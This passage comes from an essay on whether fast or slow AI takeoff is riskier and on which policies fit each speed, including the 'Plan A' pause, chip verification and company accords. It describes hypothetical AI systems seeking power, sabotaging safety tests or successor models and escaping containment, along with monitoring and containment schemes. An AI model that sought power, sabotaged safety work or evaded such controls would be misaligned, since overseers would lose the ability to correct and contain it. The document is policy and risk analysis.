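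| Cause of the catastrophe | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (influence-seeking systems) | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (optimising what people can measure) | 18% |
| War and misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

These are probabilities of a scenario given a catastrophe, whereas the formula uses the probability of a catastrophe given a speed. Most drownings in a country might happen in calm water because few people swim in storms. Similarly, respondents could have given the gradual scenarios more weight because they thought a slow takeoff was more likely, even if they also thought it was safer.

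If we count the first scenario as fast and both of Christiano's as slow, and ignore the other answers, the ratio of fast to slow is 16 to 34. If respondents gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance, their answers imply that it would be about four times as dangerous as a slow one. At 50%, it would be about half as dangerous, and at 32%, equally dangerous. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether speed raises the risk. The answers do show that many of these researchers took seriously the possibility of losing control without a sudden superintelligence.

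The survey has other limitations. People who choose to work on AI safety are probably more worried about AI than other experts. An average of 16% could mean that everyone gave about 16%, or that a fifth of respondents gave 80% and the rest gave 0%. Some answers under "Other" described variations on the three named scenarios, so the categories overlap. The survey also came years before AI systems wrote most of the code at AI companies.

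The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates risk differently in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by breaking the danger into steps. In his scenario, people become able to build AI systems that can plan and understand how to gain power, and they have good reasons to use them. Making such systems safe proves far harder than making ones that merely seem good enough to use. Some of the released systems then seek power, and nobody stops them before humanity permanently loses control, which is a catastrophe.

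No step in Carlsmith's argument requires a fast takeoff. One reader even thought the argument assumed a fairly slow one, because it discusses how people decide to release AI systems and correct their mistakes. Carlsmith replied that he meant it to cover both fast and slow takeoffs. He discussed warning shots and correction partly to answer people who think we are safe as long as no single AI suddenly becomes superintelligent.

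Speed could still change the probability of some steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance, at either speed, that every step up to the release of unsafe AI happens. If those steps happen in a fast takeoff, there is a 60% chance that the systems seek power and, if they do, a 60% chance that people fail to stop them. In a slow takeoff, those chances are 40% and 30%. The total risk is about 11% in the fast case and 4% in the slow one.

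Chan and colleagues give reasons why these later steps might be more likely in a fast takeoff. People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice problems, and they may lose the skills to fix them. Defence may also depend on physical work that AI can't speed up as much as it speeds up an attack. For example, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one by one. In computer security, attack and defence could both accelerate, so speed might matter less there. AI could also speed up safety research, which would make a fast takeoff less dangerous than its short duration suggests.

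Some of the danger may depend on the number of AI generations rather than years. According to the technology site The Decoder, Anthropic warns that if AI fully automates its own improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lose control. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious fault that all its successors inherit. After 20 generations, the chance of at least one such fault is about 18%, whether they take one year or ten. A slower takeoff reduces this risk only if people use the extra time to find faults, or if reaching superintelligence takes fewer generations.

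### Learning that takeoff is slow and making it slow

Speed and risk may share a cause, such as a fierce race between companies or the difficulty of finding new ideas in AI. If new ideas are hard to find, takeoff will probably be slow, but ideas that make AI safe may also be hard to find, so learning that takeoff is slow could be partly bad news.

Suppose that takeoff is either fast or slow, and that there is a 50% chance that ideas in AI are easy to find and a 50% chance that they are hard to find. These numbers are again invented.

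| | Ideas come easily | Ideas are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 80% | 20% |
| Risk if takeoff is fast | 20% | 60% |
| Risk if takeoff is slow | 10% | 30% |

In both columns a slow takeoff halves the risk. Before anyone knows the speed, the total risk is 27%. If researchers discover that takeoff will be slow, it becomes 80% likely that ideas are hard to find, so the risk falls by only one point, to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. If governments could instead guarantee a slow takeoff however difficult the research is, the risk would fall by seven points, to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

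If the shared cause is instead a race between companies, learning that takeoff is slow lowers the estimate of risk more than forcing it to be slow would. A slow takeoff suggests that companies aren't racing, in which case they are probably also being careful.

The reason takeoff is slow therefore matters. A low value of r may mean that all research is difficult, including research on safety. Long training runs delay more capable AI without making existing models harder to study. A chip shortage falls between these two cases, because safety researchers also need chips for their experiments. Local opposition can cause such a shortage without anyone intending to make AI safer. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

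The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, without governments deliberately slowing it down. Anyone who uses those forecasts in the formula has to add a separate case for deliberate slowing, with its own probability and risk. In the last example, that risk would be 20%, compared with 26% for a takeoff that was slow without deliberate slowing.

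## What fast and slow takeoff imply for policy

A regulator that needs two years to hire staff, write rules and start inspections will be ready early in a ten-year takeoff, but not until a year after a one-year takeoff ends. Governments can prepare for a fast takeoff before it begins, or try to make takeoff slower.

### What each speed requires

In a fast takeoff, people will mostly have to rely on what they set up beforehand. AI companies need strong security before the takeoff starts, because a thief who copies the leading model could let a rival catch up within hours. They also need to test each model before using it in their own research. Waiting to test until just before public release is too late if a misaligned model can sabotage its successor during that research.

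Companies and governments also need to agree in advance on what would make them stop. For example, they could agree that if tests show a model sabotaging safety research, the company will stop using it within 24 hours, and outside investigators will decide when the company can resume. Without such a rule, officials could have about a month to decide whether to stop, like the committee in *AI 2027*.

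Verification between states probably takes the longest to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, that could check what the chips had done without revealing secrets. If takeoff lasts a year, countries have to do most of this work before it begins.

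A slow takeoff gives ordinary law time to work. A legislature can pass an AI law in the second year and correct its mistakes in the fifth. Courts can make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, and regulators can look for patterns in several years of accident reports. In a fast takeoff, courts would mostly act too late. California took about four months just to sue OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face.

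Limits on handing decisions to AI also matter most in a slow takeoff, because they are the main protection against a gradual handover. A government could require its power grid operator to run the grid without AI for one day a year, so that its engineers keep the necessary skills. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a military limit. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". But human involvement can be nominal, for example if an officer approves 500 AI recommendations an hour, which leaves about seven seconds for each.

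The entries in the table are rough judgments.

| Measure | In a fast takeoff | In a slow takeoff | Useful at both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of models | Needed before takeoff starts | Helps, though stolen models go out of date | Yes |
| Tests before a company uses a model internally | Needed before takeoff starts | Help, alongside tests before release | Yes |
| Agreed triggers for stopping | Needed before takeoff starts | People can revise them after each incident | Yes |
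| Verification between states | Needed before takeoff starts | States can build it during takeoff | Yes |
| Disclosure of how much AI research AI does | May give the first sign of takeoff | Shows how quickly takeoff is going | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Helps if reports arrive within days | Lets regulators find patterns | Yes, if it is quick |
| Liability | Works only if fear of lawsuits makes companies careful beforehand | Makes companies pay for repeated harm | Mostly slow |
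| Laws that legislators revise | Only laws already in force matter | Legislators can correct their mistakes | Mostly slow |
| Limits on handing decisions to AI | Do little against an AI that takes over from inside a company | Main protection against gradual handover | Mostly slow |

Disclosure is among the least burdensome of these measures. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that AI companies used to publish much more about their work. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in detail. If companies also disclosed how much of their research they had automated, outsiders could see a takeoff beginning without waiting for economic growth to accelerate.

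### Which speed to prepare for first

If a slow takeoff leaves years to prepare after it has started, it may make sense to work on fast takeoffs first. Lifland's remark that slower takeoffs feel less pressing is a version of this argument.

This argument can favour preparing for a fast takeoff even if a slow one is more likely. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 30% and a slow one 70%. A small team could spend the next year writing triggers for stopping, which would cut the risk in a fast takeoff by 4 percentage points, or drafting a liability law, which would cut the risk in a slow takeoff by 4 points. Nobody would have time to write the triggers once takeoff began, so writing them now would lower the total risk by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. If someone else could draft an equally good law three years later, drafting it now would not lower the risk any further.

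However, waiting can do harm, because the institutions needed to deal with slow failures take years to build. If a three-year delay would reduce the law's benefit from 4 points to 1, starting now would be worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points, more than the triggers are worth.

Regulation can take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models began only in August 2026. More than half of a ten-year takeoff could pass in that time. Some measures also get harder to introduce the longer governments wait. A company that earns a tenth of a country's income can resist regulation better than it could when it was small, and a grid operator can't easily replace engineers who have retired.

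The priority argument is therefore a good reason to hurry with measures that would be useless if they came late, but it doesn't justify neglecting slow takeoffs. Most measures needed for a fast takeoff would also help in a slow one. Other measures help mainly in a slow takeoff, and governments should start early on those that take longest, such as training inspectors and keeping people able to run essential services. Detailed liability rules for AI accountants can wait until more companies use such systems.

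### Choosing the speed

Companies and governments can also partly decide how fast takeoff will be. One way is for companies to wait longer before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic waits 14 days, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90. If it takes ten generations of models to reach superintelligence, 14-day waits would add less than five months, but 90-day waits would add about two and a half years. A law requiring 90-day waits could stretch a one-year takeoff to more than three years, unless companies responded by making each generation a bigger improvement over the last.

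Governments could also limit how many chips companies use for research. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggests, among other measures, a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. If a company now uses half of its computing power for research, the rule would cut that amount by a factor of 2.5. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. By that estimate, an explosion that would have lasted a year would last about 1.9 years under the rule.

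In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Evaluators may notice danger sooner, but they don't slow progress unless someone acts on what they find. The other two steps could slow takeoff directly, but only if rivals agree to them.

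### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious proposal in July 2026. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The group's announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents this as a recommendation and not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the text, describes the main steps:

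1. In the late 2020s, the American president decides that the United States can't safely slow down alone and proposes joint rules to China. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.
2. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They move these chips to data centres that both countries can inspect.
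3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger AI in these data centres. Both countries set the same limit on its capabilities and raise it at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use millions or billions of these systems to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, when researchers are very confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

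During the pause, safety depends mainly on containment. The data centres' network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior, and companies keep their models' reasoning readable. If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue.

The scenario would still feel fast. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone else lives partly on a dividend from the wealth that AI produces. The longer takeoff gives people time to prevent a sudden takeover, but an economy that hardly needs human workers could also lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the last step, people would still make day-to-day policy, but if they couldn't take back the powers they had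 given to AI, they would have given up control deliberately, even if the AI served them well.

Plan A also limits how slow takeoff should be. Agreements between rivals often collapse. The last American-Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years. A country might also hide chips from inspectors. The AI Futures Project calculates that the 1.5% of chips inspectors don't find could produce an intelligence explosion after a little over a decade. As training gets cheaper, more people could also build dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide.

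Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5–20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They doubt that AI can help enough with alignment, so a decade of research by human-level AI probably wouldn't reassure them. The AI Futures Project includes a longer halt, Plan S, among its alternatives. One of its members wrote in the discussion of the group's announcement that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

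A halt delays takeoff but doesn't necessarily make it slower. If a ban lasted from 2028 to 2058 and then collapsed, takeoff could still take only a year, or less if chips had kept improving. A commenter in the same discussion added that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case controlling data centres would no longer be enough. The commenter wanted to restrict publication, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The group's member replied that restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

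### Unused computing power

The main criticism of Plan A is that it would make takeoff much faster if the agreement collapsed. Companies would keep building data centres while the agreement held back their software, creating an overhang, a large stock of computing power that someone could suddenly use for unrestricted AI research. In the scenario, this stock grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table shows what Forethought's figures imply for an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year if it had started in 2030.

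| When the agreement collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | The same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times as much | 25 times as fast | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times as much | About 600 times as fast | Less than a day |

These figures extrapolate a rough estimate far beyond anything researchers have observed, and slow experiments or training runs might prevent such speeds. But even if the estimate for 2033 were five times too high, the explosion would last only about ten weeks. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement banned them from using, and a country that cheated could use this overhang of ideas all at once.

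Plan A makes much more sense to someone who expects a fast takeoff without an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a takeoff would carry a 40% risk of loss of control, and that an agreement would cut the risk to 10% if it held but raise it to 70% if it collapsed. The agreement would lower the overall risk as long as its chance of collapse was below 50%. Now suppose takeoff would be slow even without an agreement, with a 10% risk, and that an agreement would cut this to 5% if it held but still raise it to 70% if it collapsed. The agreement would then lower the overall risk only if its chance of collapse was below about 8%.

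To discourage cheating, Plan A lets the United States and China destroy each other's data centres. The United States puts its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted permission. China puts its own in Canada, where its chips need permission from the United States.

Forethought doubts that this would work. An explosion that lasts two weeks could be nearly over by the time inspectors have confirmed it and leaders have decided what to do. A country that punished a cheater would also suffer enormous losses itself. If China destroyed America's data centres, it could expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of their economies. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would discourage a country from enforcing the agreement.

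As one fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect cheating. This would conflict with what Trump and Xi agreed in November. The proposal is meant to protect human control, but it would give AI one of the most dangerous decisions that humans now make.

Forethought's other suggestion is more promising. Governments could limit the number of chips and let software improve slowly, which would leave less unused computing power if the agreement failed. But software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can, and companies with fewer chips might turn to models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start by limiting chips because governments could later lift the limit. This is a strong argument, since allowing a new data centre is much easier than persuading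 a country to destroy a working one. Despite these criticisms, Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

### Rivals and concentrated power

Verification is meant to answer the common objection that if one country slows down, its rivals won't. It looks affordable. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. He also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese developers too. This works best while the United States has a clear lead. Copying can help China catch up, but after that China can keep improving by itself.

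The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. Their new dialogue on superintelligence will cover methods of testing advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These could help the two countries avoid mistaking an AI accident for an attack, whether takeoff is fast or slow. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, however, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his term for AI), according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

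Slowing AI down could also concentrate power. Plan A would give two governments control of nearly all the world's advanced chips, and either might use that control against its own citizens or other countries. To guard against this, the plan would have several companies in several countries reach the same level of AI and publish everything about their research except the models' weights, as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026). This would also help China catch up. Forethought worries that if the agreement then failed, China might win the race and a single dictator could end up ruling the world.

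A fast takeoff without any agreement could also concentrate power, because a small lead can become decisive. So it matters how governments slow AI down. Licences that only today's leading companies can get would protect them from competitors, while a compulsory wait before internal use would give competitors time to catch up.

### Whether existing rules could act within a year

Suppose a one-year takeoff began on 1 January 2027. Anthropic could act fastest, since a company can stop its own research in a day. But in February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. The revision dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The promise therefore wouldn't apply in a close race, when Anthropic and other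 companies would be under the most pressure to continue. Anthropic might still pause, as it showed by delaying the training of its next model, but outsiders couldn't count on it.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These standards would come about four months after the accord, much faster than most laws. But the companies still have to develop common standards for the audits, according to Folha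 de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), and nobody can legally force them to follow an auditor's advice.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. That might matter a lot to a company in a slow takeoff, but much less to one that expected to have superintelligence within months. Keeping a model off the European market also might not stop a company from using it for research in California.

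The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the year's escapes and break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that investigations could follow and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the law reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Nearly four months, about a third of a one-year takeoff, passed between the July attack and the November questions. The office was using its powers for the first time and may become quicker, but a legal challenge to a serious order could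 still take longer than the takeoff.

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, after this takeoff would have ended. The table compares the four sets of rules under fast and slow takeoff.

| Rule | One-year takeoff from January 2027 | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Can work within a day, but needn't lead to a pause in a close race | Anthropic can strengthen or weaken it many times |
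| White House accord | Auditors may be in place at the start, without power to stop anything | Congress would have time to give it legal force |
| EU powers | Can produce questions and perhaps an investigation | Can produce investigations, fines and new rules |
| Illinois's audits | Too late | Nine years of audits |

If a takeoff began in January 2027, auditors could be inside the companies without the power to stop them, while the EU could restrict a model but might not learn of the danger in time. The companies could narrow this gap before the end of December by writing a stopping rule into their auditors' contracts. For example, if an auditor found that a model had sabotaged safety tests, the company would have to stop using it internally and tell regulators the same day. A court might not enforce the contract in time, but a company would have to ignore it openly, so employees, governments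 and rivals would know something was wrong while they could still respond.
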